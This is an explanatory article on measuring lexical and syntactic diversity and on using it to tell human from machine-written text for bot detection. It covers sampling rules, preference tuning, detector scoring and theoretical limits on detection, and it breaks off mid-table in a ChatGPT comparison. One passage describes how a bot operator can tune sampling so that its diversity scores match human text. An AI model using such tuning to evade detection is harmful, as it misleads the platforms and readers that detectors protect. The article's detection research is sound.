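# Telling human from AI-generated text by its diversity, and the use of this in bot detection and fake-news filtering

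## How variety in a text is measured

Diversity statistics measure how varied a text's words or grammar are. Linguists have worked on them since the early twentieth century, largely to track children's vocabulary and assess foreign-language learners. Now that programs can write fluent prose, these statistics could also help show whether a person or a program wrote a text, if the two differ in how much they vary their words and constructions. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, list bot detection on social media, avoiding fake news and protecting democracy as possible uses of such a difference, and give a 2019 paper by Kosmajac and Keselj as an example.

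One obstacle to using variety to detect AI-generated text is that it has no single measure. Among 188 papers that put a number on diversity, Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and some names referred to more than one measure. Two studies can therefore both be right even if they report opposite results about "lexical diversity".

### How a language model produces text

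A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given everything so far. To write, a program takes the user's request as the starting text, draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats, until it draws a marker that ends the text. The pieces are words or parts of words, though it does no harm to picture whole words. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

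$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Programs often adjust the model's probabilities before they draw a word. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) describes the common adjustments. Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again sum to one. For example, if three candidate words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. A low temperature favours the most likely word more strongly, and as the temperature approaches zero the program always picks that word. Truncation rules remove unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to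 at least p. A repetition penalty makes words that have already occurred less likely to recur. Whoever runs the model can choose these settings, so the same model can produce text that ranges from monotonous to wildly varied.

Training also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further, often with human preference ratings, to follow requests. Researchers therefore have to prompt the two kinds differently. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared newspaper openings from older base models with openings from newer tuned ones. The base models could continue from a headline and the first three words of the article, but the tuned models needed explicit instructions to write one paragraph of several sentences, with no title or preamble.

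### Tokens, types and how evenly they occur

A token is each running word of a text, and a type is each different word, however often it occurs. The sentence "The more the rain fell, the more the river rose" has ten tokens and six types: "the" occurs four times, "more" twice, and "rain", "fell", "river" and "rose" once each. With $N$ for the number of tokens and $V$ for the number of types, the type-token ratio is

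$$\mathrm{TTR}=\frac{V}{N}=\frac{6}{10}=0.6$$

These measures depend on what counts as a word. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, convert text to lower case and count whatever stands between spaces or punctuation marks as a word. By that rule, "rose" and "rises" are two types, while "rose" the flower and "rose" the verb are one. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* mentions lemmas (dictionary forms) and word families as other options. Lexical density, the share of content words among all words, does not measure diversity. It is 0.4 for the sentence about the river if "more" is treated as a function word. *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015) distinguishes density from diversity but reports a strong correlation between them. It also notes that linguists disagree about which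 words are content words.

TTR takes no account of how evenly a writer uses the types. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues show this with a toy language of two words, g and m. The ten-word texts "gmmgmgmggm" and "gmmmmmmmmm" both have a TTR of 0.2, though the first uses its words equally and the second hardly uses g at all. Word entropy separates them. If $p_i$ is the share of all tokens that belong to type $i$, the entropy is

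$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{V}p_i\ln p_i$$

which gives 0.69 for the balanced text and 0.33 for the lopsided one. For the sentence about the river the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and four times 0.1, and the sum comes to exactly $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

The Simpson index is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different types:

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2 = 1-(0.16+0.04+4\times 0.01)=0.76$$

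A higher value of Simpson's index can mean more or less variety, depending on the paper. Gude and colleagues use the form above, in which a higher number means more variety. Dubois and colleagues use $\sum_i p_i^2$ alone, in which a higher number means less variety, but still call it "Simpson's Diversity Index".

An entropy of 1.61 and a Simpson index of 0.76 are hard to compare or even to picture. Ecologists, who faced the same problem with species, settled on a family of measures that Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, treats at length. The Hill number of order $q$ is

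$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

with $D_1=e^{H}$ as the limiting case at $q=1$. Each Hill number is an effective number of types: a text that used $n$ words equally often would score $n$ at every order. For the ten tokens, $D_0$ is 6, the plain count of types; $D_1$ is 5; and $D_2=1/0.24$ is about 4.17. In other words the sentence has six types, but its entropy is that of a text with five equally common ones. At the far end, $D_\infty$ depends only on the commonest word and is $1/0.4=2.5$.

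The order $q$ sets how much rare types matter. Leinster compares two bird communities, one with four species but most individuals in a single species, the other with three species in equal numbers. The first is more diverse at order 0 and the second at high orders, and Leinster regards neither verdict as wrong. Similarly, a writer who relies on a few favorite words but also uses many rare ones can score higher than another on $D_0$ and lower on $D_2$, which is one reason a study has to name its statistic. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011) applies $D_2$ to words on Twitter under the name "Simpson lexical size". All Hill numbers ignore similarity between items, so they treat "big" and "large" as no more alike than "big" and "Tuesday". *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) sets out to remove this limitation.

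Several older statistics rest on the rarest words. Words used once (linguists call them hapax legomena) number $V_1$, here four. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) gives the formulas for two measures that recur in work on authorship:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{\ln N}{1-V_1/V}\qquad\qquad K=10^4\cdot\frac{\sum_i f_i^2-N}{N^2}$$

Honoré's $R$ rises with the share of types used once. Yule's $K$ is about ten thousand times the sum in the Simpson index, so a higher $K$ means a more repetitive text. Sichel's $S$ is the share of types that occur exactly twice.

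### The effect of length

If the sentence about the river is written twice in a row, the text has twenty tokens and still six types, but its mix of words is the same.

| Statistic | Ten tokens | The same text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Herdan's C | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Words used once, as a share of tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Honoré's R | 691 | 300 |
| Yule's K | 1,400 | 1,900 |
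| Word entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Simpson index | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hill numbers of order 0, 1 and 2 | 6, 5, 4.17 | 6, 5, 4.17 |
| MATTR, window of five | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a text is followed by an exact copy of itself, its TTR halves, but its entropy doesn't change because entropy depends only on each word's share of the text. Real writers keep introducing new words as they go on, but at a falling rate. The empirical Heaps' law, also called Herdan's law, puts the number of types at $V=\alpha N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ is below one. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found exponents between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of books, web pages and tweets, each with more than a billion words. Under this law, TTR shrinks in proportion to $N^{\beta-1}$. With $\beta=0.6$, a text ten times as long has about four times as many types and a TTR about 40% as high. Their English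 books contain 2.62 billion tokens and 3.1 million types, which gives a TTR of roughly 0.001. The difference in TTR between a long machine answer and a short human one therefore mostly reflects their lengths.

The share of words used once also depends on sample size. In random samples from a collection of Bangla literature, *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) found that such words made up 4.08% of tokens when the sample was a tenth of the collection and 1.91% when it was eight tenths. The share also depends on whether it is calculated over tokens or types. In the very large collections of Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues, words used once still make up between 40% and 62% of types.

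Herdan's $C$ was meant as a remedy. *Content Reduction, Surprisal and Information Density Estimation for Long Documents* (2023) gives it as

$$C=\frac{\ln V}{\ln N}$$

*A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) compares the ordinary and simplified English Wikipedias and calls $C$ "remarkably stable" because dropping 5% of the sample changed it by less than 0.07%. But 5% is a small change in sample size. Under Heaps' law, $C$ equals $\beta+\ln\alpha/\ln N$, so it keeps changing as a text grows unless $\alpha$ is one, and it changes fastest in short texts.

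Entropy also depends on text length, although it is constant in the table. A text of $N$ tokens cannot have an entropy above $\ln N$, which it reaches when no word repeats. This maximum is 2.3 for ten words and 6.9 for a thousand, so a social media post will nearly always score below an essay. *When do finite sample effects significantly affect entropy estimates?* attributes the shortfall in small samples partly to random fluctuation in the counts and partly to rare items missing from the sample. In very long texts, the effect of length is slight. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues derived a formula in which entropy keeps growing with the logarithm of length, and measured entropy in samples of 2.5 million words or more. Entropy kept rising, but in five of the six collections the fitted slope was only 3% to 6% of the slope in the formula. The Simpson index stabilizes at much shorter lengths. If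 words came independently, its expected value in a text of $N$ tokens would fall short of the true value by a fraction $1/N$, which is 10% for ten words and 1% for a hundred.

The most popular cure is to measure every text at the same length. The moving-average type-token ratio, MATTR, takes a window of $n$ tokens, computes the TTR inside it, slides the window along by one token, and averages over all positions:

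$$\mathrm{MATTR}=\frac{1}{N-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1}\frac{V_i}{n}$$

where $V_i$ is the number of types in window $i$. With a window of five, every window in the sentence about the river holds four types, hence the 0.80. The usual window is 50. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, recommended 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and a larger window for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary, so two MATTR scores with different windows do not answer the same question. Conventions for reporting differ as well: *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) prints MATTR as the number of types per window, with values around 40.

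In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen agrees that the method removes the effect of length but objects to how it weights words. Tokens near the beginning and end of a text fall into fewer windows than those in the middle. In a five-token text made of one "a" and four "r"s, with a window of three, MATTR is 0.44 if the "a" comes first or last and 0.67 if it is in the middle. These texts are artificial, but in 180 real texts by learners of Italian, Bestgen found that words used once cluster at the ends of some texts and in the middle of others. MATTR also misses any repetition further apart than the window. For whole texts, Bestgen prefers HD-D, the average TTR over all possible samples of $n$ tokens from the text, adjacent or not. Another common index, the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), instead averages the number of tokens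 it takes for the TTR to drop below 0.72, with the count and the TTR restarting each time it does.

These methods don't help much with a fifteen-word post because it is shorter than the usual window. An analyst must either shrink the window or join several posts, which changes what the score measures.

### Variety of grammar

The formulas for word diversity also measure syntactic diversity when applied to grammatical items instead of words. The simplest such items are sequences of parts of speech. The sentence about the river contains nine pairs of neighbouring words, seven of them different, for a ratio of 0.78. Replacing each word with its part of speech leaves only five different pairs out of nine, for a ratio of 0.56, because the second half of the sentence repeats the grammar of the first with a new noun and verb. A writer can therefore keep changing the words while reusing the same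 few sentence patterns.

Gude and colleagues parse each sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, which identifies the constructions in it, such as a noun phrase without an article or a participle phrase like "killing all on board". They then compute entropy and the Simpson index over constructions the same way as over words. Their "lexical types" are grammatical classes of words (for example, verbs that require two complements of a certain kind), not vocabulary items, so a high diversity of lexical types is not the same as a high type-token ratio.

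Counting sequences of words requires more data than counting single words. *The word entropy of natural languages* (2016) points out that entropy from raw word counts assumes that words occur independently, and that counting blocks of two, three or more words relaxes this assumption. But the number of possible blocks grows rapidly with their length. The same paper cites an analysis of 70 million words of English, which concluded that entropy estimates were unreliable for blocks longer than five letters.

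### Variety and predictability

Many detectors use a quantity that looks like a diversity statistic and is something else. The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it in its context, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

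Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the words of a text. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. The Hill number of order 1 has a similar formula, but its probabilities are each word's share of the text itself rather than the predictions of a model trained on a great deal of other text.

A text's variety and perplexity can change independently. Shuffling the words of the river sentence leaves its TTR, entropy and Simpson index unchanged but sharply raises its perplexity, because models assign a low probability to sequences like "river the fell more". A famous poem with almost no repeated words has high variety, but its perplexity is very low for a model that has memorised it.

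In ordinary generation, MTLD and perplexity tend to rise and fall together. When Dubois and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, from 0.5 to 1.0, the average MTLD of its texts rose from 28 to 121 and their average perplexity from 2.6 to 38. Yet two other settings of the same model gave almost equal MTLD, 93 and 103, with average perplexities of 17 and 74. Neither score can therefore be used in place of the other, although the exact gap in perplexity means little because a few extreme texts can inflate the average.

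Writers on detection also use "burstiness" for largely unrelated things: uneven word frequencies, surprisal that fluctuates along a text, and posts that cluster in time.

### One text, one account, one collection

A diversity statistic can describe a single text, all the posts of one account, or a collection of texts by many writers or one model. The choice of this unit of analysis can reverse a result. If an account posts the same eight-word slogan a hundred times, and no word repeats within the slogan, each post has a TTR of 1, the highest possible. Joined together, the posts have 800 tokens but only eight types, a TTR of 0.01. A model whose essays each use a rich vocabulary but all resemble each other would show the same pattern on a larger scale.

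Studies of human and machine text measure diversity over different units. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* scores each of 360 texts separately. Gude and colleagues pool tens of thousands of sentences per source and compare the pools. They stress that only the distributions differ, since any collection can contain any construction. Even a real difference between pools may be useless for judging a single post, because a post contains too few constructions to show which distribution they came from. Social bots are accounts run wholly or partly by software, so the natural unit for detecting them is the account, which offers more text than a post but may mix human and automated writing.

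### How to score a detector

A detector is a program that scores each text by how likely a machine is to have written it. The score may be a single diversity statistic or a combination of many. Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags.

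Four human texts might score 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a detector, and four machine texts 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 catches all the machine texts but also flags one human text, while a threshold of 6.5 flags no human texts but misses half of the machine texts. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one. The machine text scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores human texts higher than machine texts. Dubois and colleagues lowered the AUC of some detectors from 0.99 to 0.01 just by changing how the model sampled its words.

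A detector can have an excellent AUC and still be unfit for use, because most of the thresholds that AUC averages over would flag far too many people. Many researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as the share of machine texts caught when the detector may flag at most 1% of human ones. This rate should be reported with the proportion of machine text, which affects how many flags are wrong. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts come from machines, a detector that catches 80% of them at a false positive rate of 5% flags 800 machine posts and 4,950 human ones, so about six in seven flags are wrong.

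## Theory: why machine text should differ in variety

The further apart human and machine diversity scores are, the fewer people a detector wrongly flags. The scores should differ somewhat for three reasons. Programs that sample from a model usually exclude improbable words, training on human preferences concentrates output on phrasings that raters like, and a single model writes texts that would otherwise come from many different people. Excluding improbable words should reduce variety within a single text, while preference training and shared authorship should mainly make texts resemble one another.

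### Improbable words

A perfect model of human text, sampled without adjustment, would produce text with the same statistics as human text. Any gap in a base model's output therefore comes from the model's errors or from the adjustments that programs make to hide them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found gaps from both sources when GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continued 5,000 web documents. When the program always picked the most probable word, 74% of the texts got stuck in a loop, against 0.3% of human texts, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Unadjusted sampling avoided the loops but drifted into incoherence, with a perplexity of 22.7 against 12.4 for human text. The paper attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of words that are each very unlikely but together receive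 too much probability. It proposed top-p sampling to cut off the tail, which gave a perplexity of 13.1 with p at 0.95. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that a probability cut-off can guarantee that every word drawn has some chance of occurring in real text.

The cut-off also removes words that people use. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over 5,261 human texts from fiction, news and Wikipedia and counted how often the writer's actual next word lay beyond the cut-off. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of human choices at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50, and top-p sampling excluded 8% at p = 0.9. In a smaller test with GPT-2 models, top-k sampling at k = 10 excluded 42% of the pieces of content words and 12% of the pieces of function words. The share of human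 words excluded was close to the share of probability removed. For example, a cut-off that removed 8% of the probability excluded about 9% of human words. On average, then, people used words in the tail about as often as the models' probabilities implied, which suggests that the gap between human and machine text comes from the cut-off rather than the model. But the models could still have had the wrong probabilities for particular words.

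If the cut-off causes the gap, a gentler one should make machine text harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tried rules that drop only words whose probability falls below a fixed or adaptive minimum. With Qwen2-7B, the gentlest rule lowered the AUC of simple detectors by 0.14 to 0.16. With GPT2-XL, the results were mixed, and some gentler rules made the text slightly easier to detect.

Using fewer improbable words doesn't necessarily make a text's vocabulary less varied. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, human texts had an average MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, of 95. Llama-3.2-3B scored 24 with top-p sampling at 0.3 and 76 with top-k sampling at 50, but 121 with no adjustment and 428 with a mild repetition penalty. We should therefore expect sampling to make machine text less lexically diverse than human text only when the program excludes the least probable words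 and doesn't penalize repetition.

### Uneven surprisal

If people use improbable words more often than programs do, surprisal should also vary more from word to word in human text. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, derive this formally. At each position, let the head be the smallest set of most probable words that together hold, say, 90% of the probability, according to whichever model scores the text. All other words form the tail. Let $\gamma$ be the share of a text's words that fall in the tail, and let surprisal have mean $\mu_h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$ in the head, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ in the tail. By the law of total variance, the variance of surprisal over the text is the average variance within the two regions plus the variance that comes from moving between them:

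$$\sigma^2=(1-\gamma)\,\sigma_h^2+\gamma\,\sigma_t^2+\gamma(1-\gamma)(\mu_t-\mu_h)^2$$

Now suppose that human and machine texts have the same means and variances within each region and differ only in how often they enter the tail, at rates $\gamma_P$ for people and $\gamma_M$ for machines. Subtracting one variance from the other and collecting terms gives

$$\sigma_P^2-\sigma_M^2=(\gamma_P-\gamma_M)\Big[(\sigma_t^2-\sigma_h^2)+(1-\gamma_P-\gamma_M)(\mu_t-\mu_h)^2\Big]$$

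For example, suppose people choose 10% of their words from the tail and a program chooses 2%. Suppose also that surprisal averages 1.5 in the head and 7 in the tail, with variances of 2 and 4. The variance is then 4.92 for the human text and 2.63 for the machine text. All but 0.16 of the 2.29 difference comes from jumps between head and tail.

The bracket is positive whenever surprisal varies more in the tail than in the head and the two tail rates add up to less than one, which holds for ordinary text. The sign of the difference then depends only on whether people or the program enter the tail more often. The difference is zero if the rates are equal and changes sign if the program's rate is higher. Luo and colleagues compared the rates using 150 human texts each from news, stories and Reddit answers, and a machine continuation of each text's opening. People entered the tail more often in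 all three kinds of text, though the gap was smaller for news. Detection got worse as they loosened the sampling rules, and above a temperature of 1.2 machine text could fluctuate more than human text.

The assumption that the two sources behave alike within each region is harder to defend. A low temperature moves a program's choices towards the top of the head and a high one moves them deeper into the tail, so the means and variances change along with the rates. Short texts are also a practical problem. At a tail rate of 10%, thirty words include only about three from the tail, too few for a stable estimate of variance. Luo and colleagues express their result as "spectral energy", a quantity from signal processing, and base a detector on it. They prove that this quantity equals the variance times the length of the text, so it carries no information about the order or rhythm of the surprising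 words.

### Preferred phrasings

Sampling rules affect which words a program draws from a model's probabilities, and tuning changes the probabilities themselves. Kirk and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train on preference ratings, reduces variety of style and expression. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, connect this finding to older concerns that improving the quality of generated text reduces its diversity.

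The mathematics of this training shows why. A reward $R$ stands in for the raters' approval, and the training seeks the highest average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the original model's probabilities $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum for a text $y$ and a request $x$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y\mid x)/\beta}$$

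Suppose a model has three ways to open a reply, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\beta=0.25$, the probabilities become 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The effective number of openings (the Hill number of order 1) falls from 2.9 to 1.5, although raters only mildly preferred one acceptable opening to another.

Researchers disagree about how far the penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it rules out collapse, in the sense that every output that had some probability before keeps some. In the example, the third opening does survive, but in only one reply in a hundred. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it. According to *ARMOR* (2026),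 the penalty applies when a model produces text that the original would rarely have produced, but not when it drops valid alternatives. Strictly speaking, dropping them is also penalized, but only slightly. If the model drops the third opening and keeps the other two in proportion, the penalty is $-\ln 0.75$, or 0.29, before the weight $\beta$ reduces it further.

Raters may also reward familiarity itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that identifies this "typicality bias" as a root cause of the loss of variety. If the reward contains a term $\alpha\ln\pi_0(y\mid x)$, the formula raises the original probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is the same as lowering the temperature for whole texts. With $\alpha=\beta$ and no other reward, the three openings would have probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18.

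Loosening the sampling rule may not restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the problem in the models' raw next-word scores and traces it to instruction tuning. But whoever runs a model can train it further, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents such training as a remedy, so machine text need not always lack variety.

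Concentration can make a tuned model's texts more alike as a group even while each text uses more varied words than before tuning. This can happen if raters like a rich vocabulary, because the formula then shifts probability towards texts with many different words.

### One model in place of many writers

The same split between single texts and collections arises when one model writes for many people. Suppose ten people each write a text using 100 different words equally often, and no two people share a word. Each text has an effective number of types of 100, and the ten texts together have 1,000. If a model writes ten texts that all use the same 120 words equally often, each text scores 120, but the ten together also score only 120. The actual contrast is much smaller because real writers share most of their common words. In general, the entropy of equally long texts taken together is their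 average entropy plus a measure of how much their word frequencies differ. A model can raise the average while lowering the difference.

Sourati and colleagues argue that next-word prediction itself favours common patterns and smooths over outliers. This is doubtful as a claim about training, which rewards a model for giving rare words their true probability. A base model trained on millions of writers could in principle reproduce their whole range. The argument is stronger for the systems people use, which combine tuning, cut-offs and often similar requests. Sourati and colleagues report that asking for a particular voice or point of view often captures the average of a group rather than its spread. Switching models may not help much, because different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest that shared cut-offs are one reason.

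### Why more text helps

A difference in diversity too small to see in one post can become clear over many. Suppose a diversity statistic is normally distributed over posts, with the same spread for people and machines, and the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. For a single post the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=0.2$ this is 0.56, barely better than guessing. Averaging $n$ independent posts divides the spread by $\sqrt n$, so 100 posts give the same AUC as one post with $d=2$, which is 0.92.

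Posts from one account are not independent, because they share a writer, and often topics and habits too. If any two posts from the same account have a correlation of $\rho$, the AUC for their average is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

| Posts averaged | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
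| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

At a correlation of 0.1, no number of posts gives more information than ten independent ones, and the AUC never exceeds 0.67. The correlation reflects lasting differences between accounts. More posts from a person who writes plainly give a better estimate of how plain the writing is, but they don't show whether the account belongs to a plain writer or a program. Variety among human writers therefore makes single accounts hard to classify, even though it helps distinguish a large collection of human text from machine text.

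The true positive rate is less encouraging than the AUC. At a false positive rate of 1%, averaging over 100 posts detects 37% of machine accounts if the posts are independent, but 4% if the correlation between them is 0.1.

### Limits on any detector

The pooling calculation concerns a single statistic, but there are also theorems about the best detector that could exist. They rest on the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$: the largest difference between the probabilities that the human source and the machine source give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Since the texts that a detector flags form such a set, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most $\mathrm{TV}$. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, average this limit over all false positive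 rates and obtain

$$\mathrm{AUC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.1, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.595. A detector needs a distance of at least 0.55 to reach an AUC of 0.9, and at least 0.89 to catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones.

This theorem makes detection impossible only if the distance is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. They found support in small networks trained on an artificial language and in four sizes of GPT-2, where larger models came closer to the original text. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they merged the vocabulary into five groups of words. Merging can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger. All these models were trained purely to imitate text. Preference tuning has a different goal, and a more capable tuned model need not be closer to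 human writing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text, and they give the posts of a suspected Twitter bot as an example. For $n$ independent texts, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, however small it is for one text, as long as it isn't zero. They put the number of texts needed for an AUC of $\epsilon$, up to a constant factor, at

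$$n\sim\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. The two results are consistent, because the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues also holds for bundles of texts when the distance is measured between bundles instead of single texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pairs of texts. The AUC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 for one text to 0.97 for two. Under the normal model above, a second independent text would raise it only to 0.81, so the experiment probably overstates how much an extra post improves detection.

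For dependent texts, Chakraborty and colleagues add a term that grows with the size of each group of related texts and the strength of the dependence within it. They conclude that detection remains possible at any distance above zero, but this holds only if the groups stay limited in size while their number increases. If all of an account's posts form one group, the number required grows with the number collected. When the dependence is strong relative to the distance, the number collected never reaches the number required, in line with the ceiling of 0.67 in the table.

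Both theorems also concern an ideal detector that knows the exact probability of every text under both sources. A diversity statistic reduces a text to one number, so two sources can produce very different texts and still have the same scores. A bot's operator can make the scores match by choosing how the model samples words. Dubois and colleagues tried one sampling rule that sets a small minimum probability, which adapts to the context. With it, Llama-3.2-3B almost matched people on average MTLD, and its average sum of squared word shares was 0.0065, against 0.0066 for people. With differences this small, even a very large number of posts would barely help a detector that relies on these two averages.

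## Controlled comparisons of single texts

In theory, a single machine text could have a more or less varied vocabulary than a human one. Sampling cut-offs remove rare words, but training on ratings may favour richer wording. Researchers can test which is true by giving people and models the same writing task and scoring each text separately. The task has to be the same because vocabulary depends heavily on the subject and the kind of text.

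### The older verdict

Until recently, most comparisons found machine text less varied than human text. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and concluded that researchers "almost universally" found it less lexically diverse. They cite seven studies for this and two against. Five of the seven tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT. The other two tested the open models BLOOM, GPT-Neo, Qwen2.5 and the first LLaMA. None of the seven included GPT-4 or any later OpenAI model. Terčon and Dobrovoljc warn that their findings may apply mainly to GPT-3.5, which 25 of the 44 studies used. But the two studies that disagreed also used GPT-3.5, so the model's age can't fully explain the lower diversity.

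Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics used. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), one of the seven, uses a score that amounts to a type-token ratio, which penalizes long answers, and ChatGPT's medical answers were nearly twice as long as the human ones. People also used more distinct words in total, which length can't explain because they wrote less. But that total combines many answers, so it is weak evidence about the variety within one answer. In *ArguGPT* (2023), another of the seven, GPT-3.5-turbo had a lower type-token ratio than people (0.39 against 0.46), but its essays were longer. In samples of 50 words, it used more distinct words than people did (38.7 against 37.1).

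Misspellings can also make human vocabulary look richer than it is. *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts* (Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii, 2025) compares 800 letters in which students argued about the effects of computers with 800 letters that a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 wrote to the same prompt. Words outside the 1,000 most common made up 10.4% of the average student letter and 4.4% of the average machine letter. The highest share, 57.6%, came from a student who spelled "technology" several ways, each of which counted as a rare word. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii checked 20 of the letters for errors and concluded that errors contribute to the gap but are not decisive. In 17 of the 20, at most 4% of the words were wrong, but the gap is only six percentage points, so errors could still account for a good part of it.

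The gap nearly disappeared in their second dataset, where rare words made up 30.4% of 1,000 student essays and 29% of 1,000 ChatGPT essays. ChatGPT wrote each essay from a separate prompt, whereas the Llama model had answered a single prompt 800 times. The smaller gap may therefore be due as much to the change of prompts as to the change of model.

### Four versions of ChatGPT and 240 people

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found the opposite of the older finding. They used a prompt from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The prompt asks whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specializing in one, and requires at least 250 words with reasons and examples. They recruited 240 people online, half of them native English speakers. Each half had 30 people at each of four education levels, from high school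 to doctorate. They also gave the prompt 30 times to each of four ChatGPT versions, with default settings and an added instruction to answer in prose.

Before counting, they reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "rise" and "rose" counted as one type. They then measured six dimensions of each essay:

- Volume is the number of words.
- Abundance is the number of different words.
- Variety is MATTR with a window of 50 words.
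- Evenness is how equally an essay uses its different words.
- Disparity is the average number of words in the essay that share a meaning.
- Dispersion is how often a word recurs within 20 words of its last use. The scale is inverted, so a lower score means more variety.

| Average per essay | People | All ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 273 | 466 | 468 | 543 | 350 | 501 |
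| Abundance | 131 | 249 | 213 | 263 | 207 | 313 |
| MATTR, types per 50 words | 38.49 | 42.99 | 41.28 | 41.52 | 44.18 | 44.97 |
| Evenness | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disparity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
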